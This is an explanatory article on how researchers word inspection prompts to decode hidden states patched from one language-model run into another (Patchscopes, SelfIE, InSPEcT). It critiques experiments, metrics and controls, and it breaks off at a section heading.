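# Designing inspection prompts for decoding patched hidden states

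## What an inspection prompt does

A language model computes with vectors of several thousand numbers, which a person can't interpret by reading them. One way to find out what such a vector contains is to give it back to a language model. A researcher runs the model on some text, saves one internal vector, and inserts it into a second run on a different text. The researcher words this second text, the inspection prompt, so that the model continues it with a word or description that depends on the inserted vector. The basic method needs no training and can produce any text as its answer, whereas the older method of probing needs labelled data and a separate classifier for each property of interest.

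A language model will continue any prompt, so it produces a fluent answer even if the vector holds nothing relevant or holds something that the prompt fails to draw out. The central problem in designing inspection prompts is therefore to work out how much of an answer came from the vector and how much from the prompt and the model's general knowledge.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model splits its input into tokens, which are whole words or short strings of characters. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At every token position, each layer computes a new vector from its input vectors at that position and earlier ones. The vector at a given position after a given layer is a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token,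 appends it to the text and repeats the process. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) explains this process with illustrations.

In models of this kind, a state can depend only on its own token and earlier ones, so the state at the third token can depend on the first two tokens but not on the fourth. A state's content also changes from layer to layer. The pronoun "it" enters every text as the same vector, apart from any difference due to position, and only the later layers can add information about what "it" refers to.

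### One reading, step by step

In a blog post titled *Patchscopes*, Caciularu and Ghandeharioun (2024) give an example of inspecting a pronoun's hidden state. Their source prompt, the text that produces the state, begins "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret…". They want to know what the state at "It" contains after four layers.

They run the model on the source prompt and save the hidden state at "It". This state can include information from "Patchscopes is robust." and "It", but not from the rest of the sentence.

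The inspection prompt is "cat→cat; 135→135; hello→hello; ?". Each of the first three items demonstrates the same pattern, a random string followed by an arrow and the same string again. A model trained to predict the next word should continue the pattern, so if an ordinary word stood in place of the question mark, the model should repeat that word. The question mark is the placeholder, the token whose hidden state the researcher will replace.

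The model next runs on the inspection prompt. At the chosen layer, the saved vector overwrites the state at "?", a step called the patch. No other state is overwritten, and the remaining layers run as usual. The model then generates "Patchscopes".

That word appears nowhere in the inspection prompt. It must have come through the vector, so after four layers the state above "It" already held enough to identify what the pronoun refers to. (One chosen example is an illustration and no more than that.)

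The demonstrations influence the patched position in the layers above the patch, where it can attend to the states at "cat", "135" and "hello". The model computed these states normally, and they carry the pattern, which the model then applies to whatever the patched vector represents. Changing the prompt changes what the model is asked to do with the same vector. For example, "The official currency of x", with the patch at "x", prompts the model to name a currency.

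### The notation

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) generalized the procedure. It specifies the state under inspection by a tuple (S, i, M, ℓ), where S is the source prompt, i is the token position, M is the model that processes S, and ℓ is the source layer. The notation h(i, ℓ) refers to this state.

Five more items define the intervention: (T, i*, f, M*, ℓ*).

- T is the inspection prompt. *Patchscopes* calls it the target prompt.
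- i* is the position of the placeholder in T.
- f is a function that can transform the vector on its way across.
- M* is the model that runs T.
- ℓ* is the target layer, where the vector goes in.

The patch itself is then one assignment, made during the run of M* on T:

h̄(i*, ℓ*) ← f(h(i, ℓ))

Here h̄ denotes a state in the inspection run. In the pronoun example, M and M* are the same model and f is the identity function, which leaves the vector unchanged. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also considers only this case. If M* is a different model, f usually has to be a learned mapping between the two models' vector spaces, and M* may have learned facts that M did not.

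Designing an inspection prompt means choosing T and i*. A fair comparison of two prompts keeps f, M* and ℓ* the same for both, but published experiments don't always allow this, usually because of the target layer, ℓ*. In their tests of fact extraction, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried every target layer and counted a reading as correct if any of them produced the right answer within twenty tokens. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, applied this generous rule to a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and got a country's currency right 31% of the time, averaged over the first fifteen source layers. Accuracy fell to about 10% when they used only the fifteenth source layer and the first target layer. A prompt's score under the generous rule is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in a single run.

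Hussein and colleagues suggest starting with the same layer for source and target, or with an earlier target layer when the aim is a longer description. They offer these as rules of thumb and say that there are no general guidelines yet for building the prompts.

### Why layers must remain after the patch

The wording of T matters only if the model still does some computation after the vector is patched in. This is clearest in a method where it does none.

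The logit lens, a technique from 2020, takes a state from the middle of the model and sends it straight to the last step, which normally turns a final-layer state into next-token probabilities. It computes softmax(W_U h), where h is the state, W_U is the matrix that assigns a score to every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. Ghandeharioun and colleagues treat this as a patch whose target layer is the model's last layer. The tuned lens, a later refinement, differs only in the mapping f, which is trained to make a mid-layer state look more like a final-layer one before the last step.

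When the target layer is the top layer, the patched hidden state never attends to the demonstrations. The output probabilities would therefore be the same whether the prompt repeated tokens, asked about currencies or consisted of padding. *Patchscopes* states in an appendix that the choice of target prompt T does not matter in this case.

When the vector is patched in at the last layer and the placeholder is at the end of the inspection prompt T, the wording of T doesn't affect the first predicted token. If the placeholder comes earlier, a patch at the last layer does nothing, because no later layer can carry its content to the position where the model makes its prediction. If the model generates a second token, the wording of T does affect it, while the vector affects it only through the first token.

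The repetition prompt in the pronoun example works in the opposite way. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested it by patching a state into the same layer it came from, so that all the layers above could process it together with the demonstrations. From about the tenth layer upwards, this recovered the model's final prediction more often than either lens did.

The number of layers remaining after the patch also determines which prompts can work. If a question follows the placeholder, the vector's content has to travel from the placeholder to the last token before the model can use it, and that takes layers. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, varied the target layer in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and found that accuracy was generally higher when they inserted the vector before layer 20. They tentatively suggest that a late insertion leaves too few layers for the information to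 reach the output. With more layers after the patch, a prompt can require more computation, but the model also has more opportunity to add information that the vector never contained.

### Where the method came from

Researchers had been copying hidden states between runs for years before anyone used the technique to decode them into text. They usually patched states to locate a computation. They replaced a state, checked whether the output changed, and concluded from that whether the state mattered.

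In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) used patching to test whether a single hidden state encodes more than the next token. In their example, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, reads "Madison Square Garden is located in", which it would continue with "New York City". They transplant the hidden state at "in" to the last token of an unrelated, generic prompt such as "Please, tell me something about". If the model then writes "New York City", the transplanted state must have carried information about several tokens to come, because nothing in the generic prompt suggests New York. They tried four generic prompts and noted that the intervention worked better with some than with others. They also trained a prompt for the purpose.

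*Patchscopes* and *SelfIE* followed independently in early 2024. *Patchscopes* made the prompt something researchers can vary, and showed that the logit lens, Future Lens and several other methods are special cases of its approach. *SelfIE* asked a chat model to repeat or summarise a "message" consisting of the patched state. Each group coined its own term for the second text, including "interpretation prompt" in *SelfIE* and "inspection prompt" in Hussein and colleagues' article of July 2024. All these experiments used models that are now several generations old.

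### Decodable from the state, or stored in it

The patched vector is the only thing the second run receives from the source prompt, so anything in the output that is specific to the source text must have come through that vector. This is the method's only firm guarantee. According to Ghandeharioun and colleagues, a successful reading shows that some information "can be decoded from the patched representation via the post-patching computation", but the state need not store all of that information.

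In the currency example, a researcher saves the state above "States" in a text about the United States and patches it into "The official currency of x", and the model outputs "dollar". The state may have encoded the dollar, or it may have encoded only the country, with the layers above the patch looking up the currency as they would for an ordinary typed question. The output is the same either way, so it can show that the state is enough for the model to reach the answer, but it doesn't support a claim such as "by layer 10 the model has retrieved the currency".

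Chen and colleagues met a related problem in longer outputs. One of their examples is a state that decodes as "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The state may contain that whole thought. It may also contain just the mountain, in which case the model wrote the first two words from the vector and the others from the first two words. Their remedy is to score each output token by the difference between two probabilities:

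P(token | prompt, earlier output, patch) − P(token | prompt, earlier output)

The second term comes from an unpatched control, a run of the same prompt with the placeholder left unchanged. Once the text includes "Mount Everest", the control is about as likely as the patched run to continue with "tourist attraction", so those words score near zero. The score can therefore identify words that follow from earlier text. In the currency case, though, it would not show whether the state contained the currency or only the country. "Dollar" scores high either way, because the model has no reason to write it without the patch.

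The best evidence that the second run adds content of its own comes from Li and colleagues, who trained one model on biographies of invented people and read its hidden states with a model that had not been trained on the biographies. Accuracy was zero on all six attributes, although the inspected model had learned the facts. They then reversed the roles, so that only the reading model had learned the facts. A faithful reading should have scored zero, but the answers matched the biographies 38% of the time for favourite food and 50% for board game. Some of that is probably luck, since each attribute had at most ten possible values and a match at any target layer counted. But a reading model that they had trained for the task, and that gave a single answer per question, still reached 45% on food. The person's name must have come through in the vectors, and the reading model supplied the other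 details from its own training.

Using the same model on both sides removes the mismatch in knowledge, but it is still unclear where the lookup happened and, more basically, what the vector contributes. Li and colleagues also gave the source text and the question to a Llama 3.1 model as ordinary text, without a patch. It answered 64% of the fact questions correctly on average, compared with 38% for patched readings with the same model. On questions like these, a correct reading may show only that the state preserved the words of the input.

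The prompt and the model's general knowledge can also completely override the patched state. Gong and colleagues patched in a state from a text about purple broccoli and asked the model whether the colour was green or purple. It answered "green".

A failed reading is even weaker evidence. Pal and colleagues point out that when a transplanted state does not steer the output, the information may be present but less prominent. Their trained prompt recovered upcoming tokens that the generic prompts missed.

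## Prompts that repeat a token

The pronoun example used the simplest kind of inspection prompt, one that only repeats tokens. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call it a token identity prompt and write its general form as

tok₁→tok₁; tok₂→tok₂; …; tokₖ

Each "tok" stands for a randomly chosen token, and the last one, which has no copy, is the placeholder.

A prompt such as "The official currency of x" is useful only if the researcher already suspects that the state concerns a country. A repetition prompt doesn't require such a guess, because any token in the vocabulary is a possible answer. The same prompt also works for every text and every layer, so a researcher can see how the reading of a state changes from layer to layer. However, the answer is often a single word, and the prompt doesn't show which aspect of the state that word reflects.

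### Why copying should reveal the state

When an ordinary prompt ends "hello→hello; apple→", no earlier pair contains the answer, so the model has to apply the copying rule to the last word. Ghandeharioun and colleagues expect the model to do the same when a vector replaces that word.

That last step is an assumption. A state from another text may combine several words and may already partly predict the next one, so it's unclear what a "copy" of it would be. In their conference slides, Ghandeharioun and colleagues take the state at "CEO" from a sentence about Amazon's former CEO attending the Oscars. A copy could reasonably be "CEO" (the token itself), "Jeff Bezos" (the person it refers to) or "attended" (the word that follows). The slides show "Jeff Bezos". The researcher has to work out which kind of answer the prompt has produced, which depends partly on the source layer and on where in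 the prompt they read the output.

### Tokens, demonstrations and separators

The demonstrations use "cat", "135" and "hello" because these have little in common except that each appears twice. Given "cat→cat; dog→dog; horse→horse", a model could just as well treat the prompt as a list of animals and favour another animal.

There is less evidence about how many demonstrations to use. More demonstrations should make the pattern clearer, but Ghandeharioun and colleagues didn't search for the best number and instead drew k at random between 1 and 10. They describe k as the number of demonstrations, but their formula, taken literally, leaves the last of the k tokens without a copy, so it gives only k − 1 complete pairs and none when k = 1.

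The published prompt has an arrow inside each pair and a semicolon between pairs. Other versions drop the arrow. nnterp, a software library for inspecting language models, by default puts a space between the two copies and starts a new line for each pair:

> king king
> 1135 1135
> hello hello
> ?

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) uses "[A] [A]; [B] [B]; …; [?]", where the letters stand for random tokens.

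The choice of separator changes what should come directly after the placeholder. In the published version, an arrow comes next, followed by the copy. In versions that use a space, the copy itself usually comes next, because many tokenizers store a space and the word after it as one token.

### Where to read the output

A language model computes a next-token distribution at every position of its input, so the researcher has to choose which one to use. If the prompt ends in "?" and the researcher patches the vector in there, the obvious choice is the distribution at "?". The remaining layers update the vector, and the final state at that position gives the probabilities. The researcher can also end the prompt in "?→" and read the distribution at the arrow. The arrow's position has its own ordinary state, which the patched vector can affect only through attention in the layers above the patch.

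The copying argument fits reading at the arrow better than reading at "?", because a copy should follow "?→". In the published pattern, the token after "?" should be an arrow, which the usual explanation of the method leaves out.

The two positions should also favour different answers. If a state was partway to predicting "York" in the source run, the patched vector already leans towards "York". Reading at the patched position lets the remaining layers finish that prediction, so it should favour the next token of the source text. Reading at the arrow requires the model to attend to the placeholder and name what is there, which should favour the source token itself or the thing it refers to. This argument is based on how the model works, and confirming it would require a direct comparison of the two positions.

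When the model predicts the answer from the arrow's position, some of the placeholder's own meaning can affect the answer, because that position can attend to the unpatched "?" in the layers below the patch. When the model predicts from the patched position, the meaning of "?" can't affect the first output token, because the patch overwrites the placeholder's state and earlier positions can't attend to a later token.

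*Patchscopes* doesn't state which position it read the output from, but two details suggest it was the patched one. The template ends at tokₖ, with no arrow after it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also say that leakage from the placeholder can affect only multi-token outputs. That would be false if they had read from an added arrow, where leakage can affect even the first token.

The available code is consistent with this. nnterp patches the last token of the prompt and returns the next-token probabilities at that position. Its documentation describes the prompt as the one *Patchscopes* used for next-token prediction and refers to Google's code repository. But nnterp is a separate implementation, and its separators differ from the published ones, so it isn't conclusive evidence of how the original experiment ran. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* also patches the final token and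 uses the resulting scores.

If the original experiment did use arrows, that is puzzling, because the better the model picks up the pattern, the more strongly it should predict an arrow at "?", and an arrow gives no information about the state. The risk should be greatest after an early patch, because the demonstrations can still influence the result in the many layers that remain. If the experiment used spaces, the problem largely disappears.

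*In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) adds the probabilities at "?" and "→" and compares them with an unpatched control. It uses both positions because readings from early layers mostly reflect the current token, while those from later layers increasingly reflect the next one. A change in the reading between layers may therefore reflect a shift from the current token to the next one rather than a change in the model's interpretation.

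### The next-token experiment

The main test of the repetition prompt concerns how early a model settles on its next word. Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran it on LLaMA2 (13 billion parameters), Vicuna (13 billion), GPT-J (6 billion) and Pythia (12 billion). Vicuna is an earlier LLaMA model further trained on conversations that users shared.

They took 12,000 random passages from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, then used 10,000 to fit the tuned lens and held out 2,000 for the test. They cut each passage to a random length so that the states came from many positions.

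For each test passage, the full model produces a next-token distribution, p^L, where L is the number of layers. The researchers save the state at the last position after layer ℓ, and each method has to estimate p^L from that state alone.

The repetition prompt, patched at the same layer ℓ, was compared with the logit lens and the tuned lens. The tuned lens applied a linear map, A^ℓh + b^ℓ, to the hidden state h, with A^ℓ and b^ℓ chosen for each layer to minimize the squared distance between the mapped state and the true final-layer state.

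Call the estimated distribution p̃^ℓ and its most probable token t̃. The experiment used two measures:

Precision@1 = the share of passages in which t̃ is also the most probable token under p^L

Surprisal = −log p^L(t̃)

Precision@1 counts exact matches, and higher is better. Surprisal also measures how bad a miss is, and lower is better. Suppose the full model gives "York" a probability of 0.6 and "Orleans" 0.3. A method that returns "York" scores a match, with a surprisal of about 0.5 (using natural logarithms). Returning "Orleans" is a miss with a surprisal of 1.2, while returning a token with a probability of 0.0001 is a miss with a surprisal of 9.2.

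Both measures compare the reading with the model's own output, not with the actual next word of the passage. If the model is about to predict the wrong word, a good method recovers that wrong word.

From layer 10 upwards, the repetition prompt did better than both the logit lens and the tuned lens on all four models. The largest gain was 98%, somewhere in layers 18 to 22. This is presumably a relative figure (a rise in precision from 0.30 to 0.59 would be about 98%). All the methods did worse in the first ten layers, where the repetition prompt was about level with the logit lens and the tuned lens was slightly ahead of both, perhaps because of its training.

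The relative depth of layer 10 varies by model. It is a quarter of the way through LLaMA2 13B, which has 40 layers, and more than a third of the way through GPT-J, which has 28.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute the poor early results to the model not having finished processing the meaning of its input. The scoring may also contribute. The experiment accepts only the next token, so if early states mostly decode as the current token, the repetition prompt can decode a state correctly and still score zero. The prompt may therefore extract information from layer 5 even if it scores low there.

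### What the advantage over the lenses means

Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that their comparison gives the repetition prompt more computation than the lenses, because the lenses skip the layers above the patch.

Above layer ℓ, the patched run and the source run apply the same layers to the same vector. Apart from a possible shift in position, the runs differ only in the text those layers can attend to, which is the original passage in the source run and pairs of random tokens in the patched run. The experiment therefore measures how often the model's top prediction stays the same when random pairs replace the passage from layer ℓ onwards. If it stays the same, the last position's vector already contained the information from the passage needed for that prediction.

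This is useful to know, and the lenses don't measure it. They test whether the model's last step could already use the prediction, either directly or after a linear map. A state can fail that test and still contain everything the remaining layers need. So, as in the currency example, a good score at layer 15 doesn't mean the model had selected its word by then.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that early-layer states mostly carry the information for the prediction, regardless of context. Their results support this better for the middle layers than for the first ten.

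These results may also somewhat understate the tuned lens's performance. The fitting procedure minimized squared distance to the whole final-layer vector, but both measures depend only on the top token. A map can reduce that distance by matching parts of the vector that hardly affect which token ranks first. Fitting the map to the output probabilities would have been a tougher test for the repetition prompt. However, the repetition prompt needed no fitting, while the tuned lens needed 10,000 passages and a separate map for each layer.

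Ghandeharioun and colleagues also ran the test across models, using Vicuna 13B to decode states from Vicuna 7B and Pythia 12B to decode states from Pythia 6.9B. They fitted linear maps to carry states from the smaller model to the larger one. At the best combinations of layers, Precision@1 reached about 0.7 for the Vicuna pair and 0.8 for the Pythia pair. Patching into an early layer of the larger model seemed to work best. So a repetition prompt can work on states from a different model, at least within one family and with a trained map.

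### Does the choice of tokens matter?

If any random tokens will do, a researcher can write one repetition prompt without tuning its tokens. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested this by repeating the next-token test on LLaMA2 13B with five prompts that had different random tokens and lengths. The results were similar, most clearly in the upper layers.

Similar results across prompts are least informative in the upper layers. When the source and target layers are the same, a patch near the top leaves few layers in which the prompt can affect the result, and at the last layer any two prompts must give identical results. The middle layers are a better test because the method works well there and many layers remain after the patch. Results were less stable in the lower layers, where the prompt has more influence.

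Each new prompt in the check changed both the tokens and the number of demonstrations, so the check can't show whether three demonstrations work as well as nine. If two prompts had given different results, either change could have been responsible. The two effects could also have cancelled out, though that is unlikely across five prompts. All five prompts used the same format, so the check doesn't test whether arrows, spaces or new lines make a difference. It supports only the claim that, in the upper layers of one model, a researcher who uses this format doesn't need to choose the tokens carefully.

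The same appendix describes a control with no demonstrations. The researchers filled the prompt with padding tokens, which carry no content, and put one ordinary token at the end to receive the patch. They chose the amount of padding so that this token had the same position as the token the state came from, because a model's computation depends partly on position. Overall, the padded prompt did worse than the repetition prompts.

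So the text before the placeholder makes a difference, and matching the position didn't make up for its absence. But the control doesn't show that copying helps, because replacing the demonstrations with padding removes all ordinary text along with the repeated pattern. Models don't usually make predictions after long runs of padding, and the unfamiliar input may itself have hurt the result. A better control, which the check didn't include, would keep the tokens and break the pattern, for example "cat→lamp; 135→river; hello→seven; ?". If that prompt did as well as the repetition prompt, the demonstrations would be helping merely as harmless filler.

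If the researchers read the output at "?" in a prompt with arrows, the copying rule doesn't directly imply that the state's content should appear there. The repetition prompt could then outperform the lenses mainly because it lets the remaining layers finish processing the state in a neutral context. In that case, the standard explanation of why the prompt works would be at least partly wrong, though the accuracy figures would still hold.

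### Use on later models

The models in the next-token experiment date from 2021 to 2023. More recent work has used repetition prompts as a measuring tool. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* studies how models handle multi-step tasks and tracks which answers can be decoded at each layer. It does this first with the logit lens, then with a repetition prompt on a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters. The paper uses the repetition prompt because the method was designed to decode the next token better than the logit lens does, so this analysis applies the 2024 result without testing it again.

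Other researchers have applied the method to fine-tuned models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) runs it at several strengths and uses a language model to pick the most coherent list of tokens.

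## Prompts that describe an entity or a task

When a repetition prompt returns the word "Wales", a researcher can't tell whether the hidden state stands for the country, for the title "Princess of Wales" or for Diana herself. A description prompt asks for a phrase instead of a word. Each demonstration pairs a name with a short description, and the placeholder stands where the next name would go:

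subject₁: description₁, …, subjectₖ: descriptionₖ, x

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a prompt with three demonstrations: "Syria: Country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor, Samsung ...". They chose the subjects at random and took the descriptions from Wikipedia.

Before the model reaches "x", it has processed three names, each followed by a colon and a description, so it should continue with a colon and a description of whatever the patched vector represents. Unlike the arrow in a repetition prompt, the colon isn't a problem, because the model goes on to generate a whole phrase.

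### Reading a name layer by layer

In the main example, the source prompt is only the name "Diana, Princess of Wales". Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the state at the end of the name after each early layer of Vicuna 13B and patched it into the same layer while the model processed the inspection prompt. The output was "Country in the United Kingdom" for the first two layers and "Country in Europe" for the third. For layer 4 it described a title held by female sovereigns and queens consort, and for layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife. For layer 6 it identified Diana and included her dates, marriage and humanitarian work.

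Over these six layers, the state seems to incorporate first "Princess" and then "Diana". A repetition prompt could not have shown the middle stage, because no single token expresses "the title of the Prince of Wales's wife". The details at layer 6 are weaker evidence about the state, because they may follow from Diana's name alone, as in the Mount Everest example.

### What the demonstrations fix

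The form of these answers comes from the demonstrations. The three descriptions are between two and nine words long, contain no verb and open with a nationality or a category, as short Wikipedia descriptions often do. Most of the readings follow the same form.

The demonstrations also imply that the placeholder is a name, and the model treats it as one even when the state seems to hold only part of a name. At layer 1, the state for "Will Smith" led Vicuna 13B to write "Smithsonian" and describe a museum complex in Washington. The first-layer state for "Paris Hilton" produced a description of a type of pasta, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues trace to the final token, "ton", and a misspelt "rigatoni". Pythia 12B extended the last letter of "Titanic" to "cloud" and described Apple's storage service. These states more plausibly encode a fragment of a word than a museum, a pasta or a storage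 service, and the prompt gives no example of how to describe a fragment.

The choice of subjects in the demonstrations, which are a country, an actor and a company, may also influence what kind of thing the model outputs. Of the twelve first-layer readings in the paper, seven are countries or companies, including Victoria's Secret, Johnson & Johnson and the Four Seasons hotels. Some are worded much like the demonstration for Samsung, such as "American multinational corporation". This pattern might only reflect how many famous names belong to companies. Reading the same states with a prompt about rivers, painters and chemical elements would help settle this, but the paper has no such test.

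### How the experiment scored descriptions

For the full experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the 200 most popular and the 200 least popular entities from PopQA, a question-answering dataset. They read the hidden state of each name's last token at each of the first ten layers and compared the generated descriptions with Wikipedia's.

Their main measure was RougeL. It depends on L, the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. In its usual form:

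P = L / (number of words in the generated description)

R = L / (number of words in the reference description)

RougeL = 2PR / (P + R)

For both Vicuna models, scores rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell, perhaps because of the placeholder. Rare entities scored clearly lower than popular ones. A low score for a rare entity is ambiguous because the state may identify the name correctly even when the model has little information about the entity.

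RougeL scores depend on matching the reference's style as well as on correct content. If the reference for Will Smith is "American actor and rapper", the reading "American actor" scores 0.67, even though it fits thousands of people. "Star of Men in Black and The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air" identifies him exactly but scores 0.13, all from the shared word "and". The demonstrations come from the same source as the references, so they show the model the style that scores well. A prompt with different demonstrations could score lower even if its readings were just as accurate.

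Style can't easily explain the rise over the first five layers, because the demonstrations were the same throughout. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also found similar trends with Sentence-BERT, which compares texts by meaning. The absolute scores are harder to interpret, because the paper gives no baseline, such as the score of an unpatched control or of a description of a different entity.

Hussein and colleagues later used a language model, PaLM 2, to rate how similar each reading was in meaning to the Wikipedia description. They kept the demonstrations but always patched into the first layer. In a 40-layer model, the readings typically identified the entity before layer 20. They told PaLM 2 that both texts were attempts to explain the named entity, which may have made its ratings lenient.

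Scores also depend on the model that writes the description. Descriptions of Vicuna 7B's hidden states generally scored higher when Vicuna 13B wrote them than when Vicuna 7B did. In the Pythia family, however, the smaller model wrote better descriptions than the larger one.

### Later versions of the entity prompt

Later papers have reworded the prompt. *CaKE* (2025), on editing the facts a model has learned, and *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), on multi-step reasoning, both use full sentences that repeat the name, as in "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East". *CaKE* attributes this wording to Ghandeharioun and colleagues, but the prompt printed in their paper has no full sentences.

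The new wording probably helps because the model has to repeat the name before describing it, so the output identifies the entity. With the original prompt, a correct reading such as "American actor" can leave open which actor the state encodes. But the change in prompt could also explain differences in results between these papers and the original.

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) moved further from the template. Its prompt for Llama 2 13B has ten examples, followed by a question that offers two candidate entities and asks for a one-word answer. Style no longer affects the score, but the researcher has to know the candidates in advance.

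### InSPEcT: describing a task

In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025) adapted the template to soft prompts. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors that takes the place of a written instruction. Training adjusts these vectors until the model performs a task well, and leaves the model itself unchanged. The vectors need not resemble those of real words, so replacing each one with the nearest word can give arbitrary or even contradictory text, although the soft prompt works.

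Their method, InSPEcT, uses demonstrations that pair a task description with the task's class labels. One of them is "Identify the emotion expressed in this text: joy, sadness, anger, fear". A vertical bar separates the demonstrations, and a row of placeholders follows:

task₁: label, label, … | … | taskₖ: label, label, … | x x … x

A soft prompt of 14 vectors needs 14 placeholders. The researcher runs the model on the soft prompt, saves the 14 states after one layer and patches them into the placeholders in order. If the model processes the vectors as a task description, it should write that description out in words and list the labels.

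Ramati and colleagues tested chat versions of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 billion) and Llama 3.1 (70 billion). They used five classification datasets:

- SST-2, film reviews with two sentiment labels
- SST-5, film reviews with five sentiment labels
- AGNews, news articles by topic
- Subj, subjective and objective sentences
- TREC, questions by type of answer

They left TREC out of the results because its soft prompts performed poorly and gave poor descriptions. For each task they trained twelve soft prompts, three at each of four lengths from 7 to 56 vectors, and saved copies during training.

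They used two scores. Class Rate is the share of the task's labels that appear in the description. ROUGE-1 counts words shared with a reference description, regardless of order. They took the best match among eight to ten references, and first removed common words such as "the" and "of" so that a description could not score well just by copying the format of the references.

The best descriptions contained every label and reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.8 to 0.9. Scores rose with the accuracy of the soft prompt, which is the strongest evidence that the descriptions depend on the vectors. A model given a list of text-classification tasks might well write "positive or negative" without any patch, but that guess would not improve as the soft prompt was trained further.

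Human ratings only partly support ROUGE-1, which appears to identify useless descriptions more reliably than good ones. Four graduate students rated the accuracy of 218 descriptions from 1 to 4, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with ROUGE-1. Of the 58 descriptions in the lowest ROUGE-1 band, 48 received a 1. But of the 36 in the highest band, 18 received a 2 and only four received a 4.

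### Garbled output and missing labels

Many of the informative readings are not proper descriptions. One soft prompt for news topics gave "279; in Business; Sports; Entertainment; Technology", and one for sentiment gave "ES of negativity, but positivity?". A soft prompt for SST-5 produced "yeah (100%), great (80%), okay (60%), meh (40%), bad (20%". This output contains only two of the five labels, but it shows that the task involves a graded scale.

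A label's absence from a reading is weak evidence that the soft prompt doesn't encode it. Readings of the SST-5 prompts often listed only "good", "bad" and "neutral", and Ramati and colleagues suggest that these soft prompts may not have captured the full range of sentiment. Yet with soft prompts whose readings listed only three labels, the model labelled 43.1% of "terrible" reviews correctly, so those prompts must have conveyed something about that label.

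An accurate reading may also fail as an instruction. One AGNews soft prompt had an accuracy of 95%, but its reading, a bare list of topics, had an accuracy of 8.4% when used as an ordinary written prompt. Guessing among the four labels would give about 25%, so the model presumably often failed to answer with a label.

### Do the demonstrations affect content as well as form?

Ramati and colleagues expected the readings to vary with the demonstrations. They wrote eight demonstration tasks, none of which appears in the evaluation, and read each soft prompt with three inspection prompts that contained different samples of the eight tasks. They averaged the scores, which hides how much the three readings differed.

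Ramati and colleagues also tried an empty inspection prompt and the meaningless text "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet" to check that the demonstrations affect only the format of a description, not its meaning. With the empty prompt, a news soft prompt still gave "World! Business! Technology! Entertainment! Sports!", and one description of a sentiment soft prompt was about a positive film review. With the meaningless text, the news labels came out mixed with the string "[object Object]".

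The test shows that the model can produce relevant labels without demonstrations in the prompt. It doesn't rule out that demonstrations add content of their own. The evidence is a few example outputs from different pairs of layers, without scores.

Some InSPEcT outputs suggest that content leaks from the demonstrations into the readings. One SST-5 reading is "Identify the author of this text: terrible, good, neutral". The labels fit the soft prompt, but the instruction to identify an author almost certainly comes from a demonstration about telling Shakespeare from Marlowe. Another reading is about whether "the information in this sentence" is good or bad, which resembles a demonstration about whether the information in a sentence is correct.

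### A retest on new tasks

In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) compared InSPEcT with a model they had trained to describe soft prompts. They used Llama 3.1 8B and soft prompts of 20 vectors. InSPEcT recovered all the labels for SST-2, Subj and AGNews, but only 60% for SST-5 and 16% for TREC. Even the 60% looks generous, because the word "good" apparently counted as a recovered label in the SST-5 reading they print, which begins "is not a good writer".

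To get these results, Kongsomjit and colleagues had to search 1,024 pairs of source and target layers, most of which gave nonsense. They chose among the pairs by comparing the readings with the correct answers, which a researcher can't do without already knowing what the soft prompt does.

They then tried InSPEcT on new classification tasks with five closely related labels each, and it recovered none of the labels. For a task about musical instruments, the output repeated the demonstration about Shakespeare and Marlowe. If the model can extract nothing from the vectors, it may well continue the list of tasks by repeating one already there.

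Kongsomjit and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and their comparison has a weakness. They chose one pair of layers using 50 other tasks and applied it to all the new tasks, but they seem to have searched for a pair separately for each of the original five datasets. Some of the drop may therefore come from the choice of layers.

They also dispute the link between a soft prompt's accuracy and how readable it is. Their trained model named all five labels for a soft prompt that was only 41% accurate. This suggests that a poor InSPEcT reading can result from the method even when the vectors contain the labels. It doesn't contradict the InSPEcT results, which concern a different reader.

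### Variables left untested

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the demonstrations in a description prompt. Ghandeharioun and colleagues varied the demonstrations only for the repetition prompt, where they contain no descriptions. Later work has changed the wording, the number of examples or the model, often several at once.

The evidence doesn't show how the number or order of demonstrations affects the readings. The entity prompt has three demonstrations, as do the InSPEcT prompts that Ramati and colleagues print in full. The prompt with ten also asks a different kind of question, so its results can't show whether ten descriptions work better than three. Order could matter because Samsung, which has the longest description, comes last in the entity prompt. If the model imitates the nearest example most closely, moving Samsung to the front could shorten the readings and produce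 fewer companies.

Another test would keep the format but mismatch the names and descriptions, as in "Syria: American actor, Leonardo DiCaprio: Country in the Middle East". If the readings stayed accurate, the demonstrations would be supplying little more than a format. If they got worse, the model would also be relying on the correct pairings. The test would be informative only if the hidden states and layers stayed fixed and the scoring compared meaning instead of shared words.

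## Prompts that ask a question or give an instruction

A chat model is a language model trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. A researcher can ask such a model about the placeholder without giving demonstrations, so no examples about Samsung or Shakespeare can leak into the reading. But the question then has to determine both the form of the answer and the aspect of the state it describes, and the words of the question can also leak into the reading.

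### The patched state as a message

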